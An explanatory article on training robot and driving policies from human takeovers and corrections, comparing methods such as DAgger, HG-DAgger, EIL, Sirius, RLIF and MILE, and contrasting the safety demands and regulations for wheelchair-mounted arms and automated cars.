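# Learning from human interventions in assistive robotics and autonomous driving

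## What does learning from human interventions mean on an assistive robot and in a car?

Learning from human interventions is a method of training a robot or vehicle while it operates. A person watches the machine or shares the controls with it, and can override its actions. Software records each override, and engineers use the recordings as training data so the machine needs less correction later. Researchers have applied the method to assistive robots and automated cars, where the person's situation is quite different.

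Suppose a wheelchair user with little movement in her own arms uses a joystick to control a robot arm attached to the chair. She pushes the stick towards a cup on the table. The arm's software estimates from her first movements that the cup is her goal, and it adds its own motion to line the gripper up with the handle. Then the arm starts to veer towards a bowl beside the cup, and she pushes the stick the other way until the arm comes back.

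Suppose a car steered by a learned model drifts towards the kerb where the edge marking has worn away. The driver grips the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane, drives for a few seconds and then switches the automation back on.

Both people have made an intervention, an act by which a person overrides or alters what the machine is doing. The push on the joystick and the turn of the wheel are corrections, the actions a person supplies during an intervention. The wheelchair user is using shared autonomy, in which her input and the robot's own action combine towards her goal. The driver is supervising vision-based driving, in which a learned model plans mainly from camera images, with or without other sensors.

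### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

An assistive robot and a self-driving car both choose their movements using a policy, a learned rule that maps what the machine observes (such as a camera image or the angles of an arm's joints) to what it does next. The first policy usually comes from demonstrations, in which a person does the task by hand while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions many times a second. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy to predict the person's action from the readings. ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s, learned highway steering from camera images in this way.

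A steering command changes what the camera sees next, whereas a spam filter's decision doesn't affect which message arrives next. Cloning doesn't account for this. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, ran into the problem with a small camera-guided drone that flew among trees. Their pilot steered around the trees early, so the recordings consisted mostly of straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned policy steered slightly worse than the pilot, and sooner or later the drone was heading straight at a trunk, closer than the pilot had ever been. The training data had no examples of the hard turn it needed. Small errors lead to unfamiliar states, where the policy makes larger errors that take the machine even further from the demonstrations. This is usually called compounding error.

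*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives worst-case bounds on how much a policy's mistakes can add to its cost. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, so the total cost is at most T. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. A cloned policy can then cost up to T²ε more than the expert. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and in the worst case everything after that mistake goes wrong too, at a cost of up to T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 10 out of a possible 100.

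The same paper introduced DAgger, a training procedure whose bound is uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on states the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over at the next step. Ignoring the constant, the numbers above give 0.1 instead of 10 when u = 1. This comparison favours DAgger because it assumes the same ε for both, although a learner's own mistakes can produce states that are harder to learn. It also depends heavily on u, which is small for a drift towards the kerb that a driver can correct in a second, but not for a collision. In the worst case u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

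Later theory has both lowered and raised the bound for cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert can grow at most linearly with T under three conditions. Training must use logarithmic loss (a penalty based on the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action), the same deterministic policy must apply at every step, and the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. Under these conditions, DAgger-style querying has no guaranteed advantage over cloning without further assumptions.

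The worst case is much worse for continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint speeds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs smooth, stable systems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone grows exponentially with the length of the task. In a simulation of one such system, the cloned policy eventually strayed further than random commands or no commands at all. Two techniques now common in robotics reduced the drift: action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by sampling. These results do not contradict the milder guarantees, which, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), require a closeness to the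 expert that is not feasible to estimate for continuous control. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with task length for a simulated walking robot with continuous controls, so exponential growth is possible but not inevitable for a particular arm or car.

### DAgger

The idea of DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) is to collect the expert's advice in the situations that the learner's own mistakes bring about. It runs in rounds:

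1. The expert demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning yields a first policy.
2. That policy controls the machine, and a computer logs every state that it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. For each of these states the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
4. The engineers add the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier data and train a fresh policy on the whole.
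5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In an optional variant the machine carries out the expert's action some fraction of the time, and the fraction shrinks from round to round.

Ross and colleagues tried the procedure on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. More laps of expert driving did nothing for the cloned controller, because one good lap is much like another and contains no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap of training per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. (A fall cost nothing, as the game put the kart back in the middle of the track.)

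Step 3 is awkward for a human because the policy controls the machine and the person's actions are only recorded. In the 2012 drone experiment, the pilot had to use a joystick that did not control the drone. He could easily choose between left and right, but without seeing the drone respond he could not judge how hard to turn, and he tended to turn too much. He also had to react to the drone's movements instead of following his own plan, which delayed his commands. The team drew a line on the video to show roughly where his command would have taken the drone, and let him label the flights afterwards from a replay at one-third speed.

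In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people each taught a robot to push one object clear of a cluster, once by demonstration and once by labelling the robot's own attempts afterwards. After 60 trajectories, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on retroactive labels 40%, though this was only one task with ten people. In simulated grid worlds with a flawless artificial expert, the same researchers found that DAgger clearly beat cloning when the policy was a simple linear model but had no noticeable advantage when the policy was highly expressive. So people's difficulty with labelling can outweigh its theoretical benefit, at least where the policy is flexible and demonstrations are plentiful.

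### HG-DAgger

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) kept the rounds of retraining but changed who holds the controls. HG stands for human-gated, meaning that the person decides when control changes hands; in a robot-gated scheme, the machine decides. The first policy again comes from cloning, and it drives while the expert watches. When she judges that the car has left the safe region, she takes sole control and steers it back. She hands control back once the car is safe, and the computer adds only the stretch she drove to the training data. After a batch of such runs, the engineers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far and start the next round.

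The recoveries begin in the kind of state that the original demonstrations lacked. Because the expert has full control during a recovery, she also feels the car respond to her. Mixing her commands with the policy's from moment to moment, as in DAgger's optional variant, can make the controls seem to lag, and people change their behaviour when that happens.

Kelly and colleagues tested the loop on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a simulated two-lane road. A safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout. A second person taught the policy from an auxiliary wheel and pedals, turning the wheel to take control and pressing a button to give it back. In these tests, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers consider these runs too few to be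 conclusive. The policy also worked from distances and position, with lidar and precise localisation on the car, so the experiment is only a forerunner of vision-based driving.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's uncertainty. They built the policy as an ensemble of neural networks and measured its uncertainty by the spread of the networks' outputs. The threshold was the average uncertainty at the most recent takeovers. In simulation, runs that began above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of runs that began below it.

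During training, safety depends entirely on the person, and Kelly and colleagues call the method unsuitable where a human cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. Researchers still use this loop. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) builds on it to study late takeovers. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) combines online behaviour cloning with a human in the loop for cars. *ROVE* (2026) extends learning from takeovers to humanoid robots. Because these robots are complex to operate remotely, its method treats the human corrections as a mixture of good and bad.

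### Takeover and shared autonomy

In HG-DAgger, the person intervenes through a takeover and has full control until handing it back. Exactly one party is driving at any instant, and the log can show precisely when control changes. An older robotics term for this is traded control. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues distinguish it from shared control, in which the actions of human and robot combine. They reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, and assistive robotics was the largest application, with 49 papers. Arbitration is the rule that decides how much weight each party gets. The human's weight is all or nothing in a takeover, but it can be anywhere in between in blended control.

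Some designs fall between full handover and shared control. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes a division of labour in which the user positions the gripper while the robot handles its orientation or grip force. In CR-DAgger, a method covered in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), the operator makes small continuous adjustments while the policy keeps running, and the robot learns a supplementary policy from them. Each setting also has exceptions to its usual form. Farhadi and colleagues list assistive schemes that hand over control entirely, and driving researchers have built controllers that a driver and a car share.

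Blended control complicates training because there may be no clear moment when a correction begins. The wheelchair user keeps her hand on the joystick throughout. When the arm bends towards the bowl and she pushes left, the log shows the stick somewhat further left than a second earlier. She may be correcting the robot, or she may have reached the next part of her own route to the cup. Her input also contributed to the faulty movement, so the engineers cannot attribute the whole error to the policy.

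Even a clear-cut correction is harder to interpret on a robot arm than in a car. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, call mixed control "relatively straightforward" in driving, where the human can take the wheel. Robot arms often need force feedback, and a learner cannot assume that the corrected movement is the best one. A driver's recovery is close to the path the car should have taken, while a push on a robot arm is good evidence of the direction the person wanted but weaker evidence of the distance.

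### Who the human is

The person who intervenes on an assistive robot is also the person it serves. She may control it with a joystick or with a sip-and-puff device, which responds to her breath. Farhadi and colleagues treat the human as the team leader who sets the goals, and she knows best which cup she wants. But her limited movement, which is why she uses the robot, also limits the corrections she can make. HG-DAgger relies on an expert who can do the task unaided whenever the policy fails, and she often cannot.

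In a car, the supervisor can do the task, and supervisors differ mainly in why they are there. A safety driver in a development vehicle is paid to supervise. The owner of a car with automated steering is trying to get somewhere and corrects the car along the way, usually without intending to teach it. Both are in the car, so they would be in the crash if they reacted too late.

In the pilot study in *AURA* (2026), a human operator supervised a wheeled robot on real pavements and took over by teleoperation when necessary, on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 km. The robot could complete every route with a human ready to step in, so the researchers compared systems by how much human operation each needed and by the number of emergency interventions per 100 metres. Companies will use such supervision widely only if it pays for itself. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), on human-in-the-loop training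 for real cars, lists the demands of continuous oversight on operators among the obstacles to large-scale deployment.

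## What can a robot learn from a single takeover?

The parts of a run that HG-DAgger discards are also informative, because the expert chose when to step in and usually chose not to.

Suppose a small car drives itself down a corridor while a supervisor watches, and the log of the run has ten steps. The policy drives steps 1 to 6. It keeps to the middle for the first four steps, then drifts towards the right-hand wall in steps 5 and 6. The supervisor takes over at step 7, steers left, and hands control back to the policy for step 10.

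### Three signals in the log

The supervisor's steering in steps 7 to 9 is the correction. It shows what to do near a wall, as long as her action is good for the car's position.

The timing of her takeover is a separate signal. A takeover at step 7 suggests that the policy had just done something wrong or was about to. This inference holds if her decision to take over depends on how well the car is driving, and if she reacts soon enough that the mistake falls within the last few steps. She doesn't have to drive well herself, since many people can see that a car is about to hit a wall even if they would steer it away badly.

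She left the car alone in steps 1 to 6 and in step 10, which suggests that its driving was acceptable, provided that she was watching and would have stepped in if it weren't. One step without intervention is weak evidence, but a typical log contains far more of these steps than corrections.

Steps 5 and 6 are ambiguous, because she let them pass and then took over. Four methods treat them differently. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), first set out in *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues), sorts steps into acceptable and faulty ones. Sirius, from *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), copies some steps more strongly than others. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns the takeover into a penalty for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık) fits a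 model of when the supervisor steps in.

| Step | Event | EIL | Sirius | RLIF | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Policy keeps to the middle | Cost at or below the threshold | Weight 1 | Reward 0 | "No takeover" |
| 5 | Policy drifts | Cost above the threshold | Weight 0 | Reward 0 | "No takeover" |
| 6 | Policy drifts further | Cost above the threshold | Weight 0 | Reward −1 | "No takeover" |
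| 7–9 | Supervisor steers | Her action has the lowest cost | Weight 1.67 | Reward 0 | "Takeover", plus an action to copy |
| 10 | Policy drives again | Cost at or below the threshold | Weight 1 | Reward 0 | "No takeover" |

For EIL and Sirius, the table treats the last two steps before a takeover as faulty. The published versions used the last 15 steps, which is more than this log contains. The entries for step 10 assume no other takeover follows soon after.

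### Expert Intervention Learning

EIL aims for driving that is good enough for the supervisor to leave alone. It gives each action a in each state s a cost score Q(s, a), and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the log, by adding up the violations and making the total as small as possible:

minimise Σ_G max(0, Q(s, a) − B) + Σ_F max(0, B − Q(s, a)) + λ Σ_H Σ_a′ max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

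G stands for the good-enough steps (1 to 4 and 10), F for the faulty ones (5 and 6) and H for those under human control (7 to 9). A good-enough step adds a penalty only if its score is above the threshold B, and a faulty step only if its score is below B. The last term adds a penalty for every alternative action a′ that scores lower than the supervisor's own. The constant λ sets how much weight copying her gets relative to the threshold penalties.

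HG-DAgger in effect keeps only the last term. A policy trained that way could copy the recovery in steps 7 to 9 perfectly and still drift at step 5 on every run, because its training doesn't penalize the drift. Spencer and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a policy can have zero training loss and still need the expert to step in every time.

The learner can also train with the first two terms alone. It then needs only a record of when the supervisor pressed a stop button, without any steering from her. Spencer and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of training, at least one of the resulting policies violates the threshold almost as rarely on its own runs as the best policy chosen in hindsight. The proof requires a convex penalty, which rules out most neural networks. The result is still relevant to assistive robots, because a wheelchair user may find it much easier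 to stop a robot arm than to steer it.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn in a corridor. One human expert supervised, told to intervene as consistently as possible. EIL's policy drove without collisions after 311 steps of human control, or about a minute. HG-DAgger needed only 223 steps, but its final policy steered about 60% more jerkily than EIL's, probably because it had trained mostly on abrupt recoveries. Behaviour cloning was still crashing after 1,680 steps of demonstration. The car located itself with lidar and a map, so the experiment did not test vision-based driving.

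EIL did better in simulation, where it needed the fewest steps of expert control on both a straight corridor and a right turn. The expert there was a program that scored actions with the same kind of formula as the learner, using the same features. A person is unlikely to match the learner that closely.

### Sirius

Sirius keeps behaviour cloning and changes how much each step counts. It sorts the data into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot steps and the robot steps just before an intervention. The objective is a weighted version of cloning:

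maximise the average of w(c) · log π(a | s), where w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action, P(c) is the share of class c in the data, and P*(c) is the share the engineers want it to have. Liu and colleagues set P*(c) to one half for interventions and to zero for the steps just before an intervention. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest.

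Three of the ten steps in the corridor log are interventions, so each has a weight of 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. The five ordinary robot steps each have a weight of 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. Interventions are usually much rarer. If they made up 5% of the data, each would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.05, or 10.

Sirius trains the policy to repeat what it did in steps 1 to 4, on the grounds that the supervisor allowed it. The weight of zero removes steps 5 and 6 from training, so Sirius stops reinforcing the drift but, unlike EIL, doesn't discourage it.

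Sirius and EIL both use a 15-step window, but for different reasons. The operator in the Sirius experiments took about 2 seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. EIL's window matches how far its car planned ahead, about 3 metres. Both windows are fixed guesses, and people's reaction times vary.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four robot-arm tasks, each supervised by a single human operator. Two were in simulation (fitting a square nut over a column and hanging a wrench on a hook) and two were in the real world (pushing two gears onto their shafts and packing a coffee pod into a drawer). Training began with 30 to 80 demonstrations, and each round of deployment lasted until there was a third as much correction data as demonstration data. The researchers compared Sirius with plain cloning, an offline reinforcement learning method, and IWR, an earlier weighting method that does not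 single out the steps before a takeover. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks, beating the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The 27% is a rough figure because the real-arm results come from one training run per method and 32 trials each.

Success peaked when interventions made up half of the weighted data. Liu and colleagues also limited storage to 500 runs and compared five ways of choosing which to delete. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions was the only method that worked as well as keeping everything, even though it discarded about 85% of the data in the nut task. So runs with takeovers seem to be much more useful than smooth ones, at least once the policy has plenty of smooth ones.

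Later systems also use takeovers to train a monitor. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), the intervention labels train both the policy and a set of anomaly predictors that monitor the robot as it runs. *ARMADA* (2025) combines automatic failure detection with human control and reports that the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA started from a higher share because it rewinds the robot after a failure, so the larger fall does not by itself show that it needed less help in the end.

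### RLIF

Copying a correction can teach the wrong lesson. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have learned to stay out of the situation. RLIF therefore uses the timing of the takeover as its reward and never requires the policy to copy the person:

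maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ = −1 if the person takes over at the next step, and 0 otherwise

The policy learns to avoid takeovers, and the discount factor (γ = 0.99) makes those further in the future count slightly less. In the corridor log, the penalty falls on step 6. All ten steps, including the supervisor's, go into the training data, but her actions receive no special credit.

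Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps, discounting it at each one. In this log alone, the total discounted reward is −0.99 from step 5 and −0.95 from step 1, so keeping to the middle looks almost as bad as drifting. Only other runs can show that steps 1 to 4 were not at fault, because in those runs a car in the middle of the corridor usually continues without a takeover. RLIF therefore needs more data than a method that decides in advance which steps were at fault.

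Its assumption about timing is explicit:

P(takeover) = β if Q(s, person's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

In this formula Q is a value, so higher is better (in EIL it was a cost). The person usually steps in when she judges her own action to be better than the robot's by more than a margin δ. In the simulations β was about 0.95, so she missed about 5% of the bad actions and stepped in on about 5% of the acceptable ones. The formula separates judging from driving, so it allows for a person who can recognise good driving but can't drive well herself.

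Luo and colleagues use this separation to derive a guarantee. Let V be the total reward that a policy earns on the real task, with V* for the best possible policy. Then:

V* − V(learned) ≤ the smaller of V* − V(judge) and V* − V(driver), plus δε / (1 − γ)

V(driver) measures how well the person drives, and V(judge) measures how well a policy would drive if it were as good as her judgement. ε is the rate at which the learned policy's actions differ from theirs. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V* − V(driver), so it gets worse when the person drives badly, however good her judgement is. Under the timing assumption, RLIF's guarantee is at least as strong as DAgger's, but both are upper bounds, so either method could do better in a particular run.

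For their main comparison, Luo and colleagues trained programs of different skill to intervene as simulated experts for a robot hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. On the walking task, where a reference expert scores 100, RLIF trained a policy that scored 103 with interventions from an expert that scored only about 20. HG-DAgger and DAgger both scored 12 with the same expert. The gap was much smaller on the pen task with a skilled expert, where RLIF succeeded 88% of the time, HG-DAgger 73% and DAgger 78%.

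These results are for experts that act poorly but time their takeovers very well. In the walking task, a value function trained to the standard of a top expert determined when the weak experts took over. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one trained on data from a 10% expert, the score fell from 103 to 34.

In the tests on a real arm, a person watched the arm and took over with a 3D mouse. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, RLIF learned in six rounds to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. Training took 20 minutes, including resets and computation, so the person controlled the arm for less time than that. RLIF also learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95% success. The timing of a real operator's interventions was therefore informative enough for these two tasks, but the conditions were favourable because the tasks were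 short and a single operator gave them full attention.

Other reinforcement learning systems use takeovers as data and get their reward from the task itself. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HIL-SERL, which keeps one store of all experience and another of demonstrations, and puts human corrections in both. Steps 7 to 9 would go into both stores and the other steps only into the general one. Lin and colleagues' own system leaves most of the intervening to software, though a person still stood by to override it. On five real manipulation tasks, it needed human control 0.77% of the time, against 54.03% for HIL-SERL, and its average success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

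### MILE

MILE starts from the fact that a supervisor has to decide before she sees the robot's next action. She compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do. Someone who sees an arm heading for a glass jar on the edge of a worktop will probably step in, but she might let it go if the jar is plastic, because less is at stake. Korkmaz and Bıyık put this into a formula:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, her action) − the average Q(s, a′) over the robot actions she expects − c)

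Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant c represents the effort of intervening. When taking control requires more effort, a person will tolerate more before doing it.

The robot can't observe her Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that she chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, which lets them replace differences in Q with differences in the log-probability of her actions. They then train two neural networks together. One represents her own policy and later controls the robot. The other represents her expectations of the robot, and they discard it after training. For continuous actions, the objective is:

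minimise λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂

J₁ measures how badly the model predicts whether she was in control at each of the ten steps. J₂ measures how improbable her actions in steps 7 to 9 are under the learned policy. Both have equal weight in the experiments.

Suppose c = 1, and the model estimates at step 3 that her own action is 0.2 better than what she expects from the robot. The predicted probability of a takeover is then Φ(−0.8), or about 0.21. She doesn't take over, so the penalty is small, at −ln 0.79, or 0.24. At step 7, where she does take over, the same estimate would give a penalty of −ln 0.21, or 1.55, and training would increase the estimated difference. The policy thus learns from the steps where she stays silent without being trained to copy the robot's actions there, as it would be in Sirius.

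MILE treats the steps just before a takeover like any other steps without an intervention, so it counts steps 5 and 6 as "no takeover". The model can account for this by inferring that she expected the car to straighten up, but it can't represent her waiting to see whether it would. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge as a limitation that the model uses only the current state, while people often watch a problem develop before they act.

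Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF in simulation, on a lunar lander and three robot-arm tasks. Each method had about as much intervention data as MILE collected in 15 runs. MILE came first or joint first on all four tasks. On two of them, with one run per round, it matched the expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it. However, the simulated supervisors used MILE's formula to decide when to intervene, which gave MILE a considerable advantage. RLIF also had far less data here than in the RLIF paper's simulations, which used 500 runs, so the two papers' results don't conflict.

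The evidence from real people is more persuasive. One person used a game controller to supervise a real robot arm as it tried to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods barely improved. This comparison did not include RLIF. Ten people aged 20 to 28 then supervised the same task, and the model predicted their takeovers better than either a neural network classifier or always guessing "no takeover". In one part of the study they had no instructions about how often to intervene, so the model can handle at least some natural variation.

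### When people step in needlessly, miss faults or steer badly

Suppose the supervisor takes over at step 7 because a shadow startled her, although the car drove well in steps 5 and 6. Sirius loses two good steps and gains three sensible ones, so the false alarm does little harm. EIL marks two good steps as faulty, which contradicts the labels of similar steps in other runs. MILE infers that her action was much better than what she expected from the car. RLIF is the most vulnerable, because its reward comes only from the timing of takeovers. When Luo and colleagues made the simulated expert step in at random, the walking score with the weakest expert fell from 103 to 19, about the expert's own level. On the hopping task, the score fell only from 108 to 75. RLIF evidently works despite occasional false alarms, which its ordinary simulations included, but not when the timing is unrelated to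 the robot's mistakes.

Inconsistency also hurt EIL. For a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used an artificial expert that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Even a consistent supervisor can step in too often or too rarely. In simulation, a very strict expert slowed EIL's learning because the car never got into enough trouble to learn from it, and a very lenient one gave the car too little feedback to learn at all.

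Now suppose she is looking at her phone. The car keeps drifting and scrapes along the wall at step 8, but she never touches the wheel. EIL labels all ten steps as good enough, Sirius trains the policy to repeat them, RLIF gives each a reward of 0, and MILE records ten steps without a takeover. All four methods fail here because the signals they use don't record the scrape. HG-DAgger would avoid this error but learn nothing from the run, since it ignores steps without a takeover.

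Misplaced trust has the same effect on the log. MILE is the only one of the four that can represent it, using a network that models the supervisor's expectations, though it has no term for distraction. But MILE estimates those expectations from the same takeovers and periods without takeovers, and a supervisor who wrongly expects good driving can leave the same record as one who is watching good driving.

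The experiments hardly test this case. RLIF's simulated expert missed 5% of bad actions, but independently at each step, so it would miss three in a row about once in 8,000 times, whereas a distracted person misses every bad action until she looks up. In the Sirius experiments, the operator watched constantly and made sure the arm completed every task, which kept unnoticed failures out of the data. A fault that the supervisor regularly overlooks is even worse for RLIF, because nothing trains its policy to avoid it.

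Finally, suppose she steps in at the right moment but steers much too far and nearly hits the opposite wall. Sirius is the most vulnerable to this error, because it gives her actions extra weight and cannot tell good ones from bad. EIL also copies her, although engineers can lower λ or label the beginning of her recovery as faulty. MILE allows for random errors in her steering, and its policy outperformed the simulated expert, but if she habitually turned too far, it would still learn that as her preference. RLIF handles this case best, as the walking experiment showed, as long as she judges well when to step in. Two methods for driving, proxy value propagation and predictive preference learning, also learn from how the person's action differs from the one the policy proposed.

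An attentive, trained safety driver nearly meets the assumptions of all four methods. RLIF, or EIL with a stop button, would suit a wheelchair user who judges the arm's movements better than she can correct them. Either way, the log has to record when she intervened, which is often unclear under blended control.

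## How do the two settings differ in what safety requires?

A person takes time to intervene, and the machine keeps moving until they do. How much harm it can do in that time depends on its mass and speed, who is nearby, and whether it can stop safely.

### Exposure and energy

A wheelchair-mounted arm mainly endangers its own user. She sits within its reach for hours, and it can spill tea on her or press a fork into her lip. A carer who sees the arm coming can step back, but the user may not be able to move away.

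A car endangers both its passengers and strangers, who never agreed to share the road with a policy in training. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's driver-assistance system for years. He wrongly assumed the system was on and bent down to pick up his phone, and the car veered into the oncoming lane. He suffered broken bones and a concussion, and his mistake also put people in oncoming traffic at risk.

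Kinetic energy gives a first measure of the difference. It is half the mass times the square of the speed:

Car: ½ × 2,000 kg × (30 m/s)² = 900,000 J

Arm: ½ × 5 kg × (0.2 m/s)² = 0.1 J

The car carries nine million times as much kinetic energy as the arm. The arm's 0.1 J is the energy a 100-gram apple gains by falling 10 cm, while the car would have to fall about 46 metres to gain the energy it carries. The car also needs far more room to stop. Braking at 5 m/s², it takes 6 seconds and 90 metres, while the arm stops within 2 cm even at a gentle 1 m/s².

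### Why energy is misleading for feeding

These figures are reassuring for an arm that brushes against a shoulder, but much less so for one that puts food into someone's mouth, where 2 cm is a large distance.

Kinetic energy accounts only for the arm's motion at first contact, but its motors can keep pushing after that. A controller that presses with 20 N while the fork moves 2 cm does 0.4 J of work, four times the arm's kinetic energy. If the fork then comes to rest against the palate, its kinetic energy is zero but it still presses with 20 N. Contact area also matters. A force of 20 N produces a pressure of 0.1 N/mm² over 2 cm² of the back of a spoon, but 10 N/mm² over 2 mm² of fork tips.

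Most people would pull their head back at once if a robot arm pressed on it. A user with weak neck muscles and a headrest behind her can't, so the force lasts until the arm stops pressing.

A feeding robot can make a person choke while using hardly any force. It can move the spoon slowly to exactly the right place but bring too large a piece of food, or bring it before the person has swallowed the last one. Someone who controls the arm with a sip-and-puff device can't easily use it with a spoon in their mouth, so they need another way to stop the robot. The robot also needs some knowledge of food. Farhadi and colleagues mention SAVOR, a feeding system that chooses utensils and movements based on the food's softness and shape, then adjusts its plan using sight and touch.

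### When stopping is dangerous

An assistive robot arm can usually freeze safely. But freezing can be dangerous if the arm has a fork in someone's mouth or has already tilted a hot cup, so it should first back the fork out slowly or level the cup. An arm without brakes can also sag if it loses power.

A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for drivers who need 90 metres to brake. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets rules for systems that steer, accelerate and brake while a driver supervises. Under the 2024 text, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds, and give a stronger warning within another 3. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop no more than 10 seconds later. At 30 m/s, the car travels 540 metres in those 18 seconds. If the car can change lanes by itself or after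 the driver confirms, it must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway when that is possible and safe.

Switching off abruptly can also be dangerous. If the car reaches the limits of its steering support and starts to drift over a lane marking, the regulation requires the system to keep helping as far as it can while it warns the driver.

The difference in safety requirements affects what a person can teach by stopping the machine. EIL can learn from a stop button alone, which suits a robot arm that can safely stop moving. Stopping a car on a motorway would often be a mistake, so the supervisor also has to steer.

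### Rules for assistive arms

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for personal care robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, the 2014 edition was the first to set safety requirements for such robots. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 and will replace the 2014 text. According to Farhadi and colleagues, the standard requires makers to demonstrate forces that yield on contact, failsafe behaviour and predictable handling of faults.

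ISO's 2024 draft of the new edition has separate clauses on collisions, physical human-robot contact, mental stress, and the robot's autonomous decisions. It also lists power failure and shutdown as hazards, so under the draft a robot without power is not necessarily safe. For many hazards, the draft covers inherently safe design first, then added safeguards and information for the user, and finally verification.

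The new edition of ISO 13482 excludes medical applications. A robotic arm that a company sells to compensate for a disability may count as a medical device, and the company must then follow medical-device rules regardless of which parts of the standard it adopts.

Limits on contact force come mainly from factories. ISO/TS 15066, which covered robots that work beside people, is now part of the revised ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report. These limits don't automatically apply to a robot arm in someone's home. A designer could borrow them for an arm that might bump into a shoulder, but they are a poor guide for a fork that is meant to enter the mouth of a person who can't move away.

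### Rules for cars

The UN's vehicle rules depend on who has to watch the road. Under Regulation 171, the driver must always watch it and remains responsible even when the system starts a manoeuvre. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives under set conditions and drivers can do something else until the system signals them to take over. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), which became Regulation 185 according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026). These rules require a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the driverless system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

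Regulations 157 and 171 are changing. The Council of the EU listed both among the rules that the forum might amend in June 2026. One April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let drivers keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on highway-like roads.

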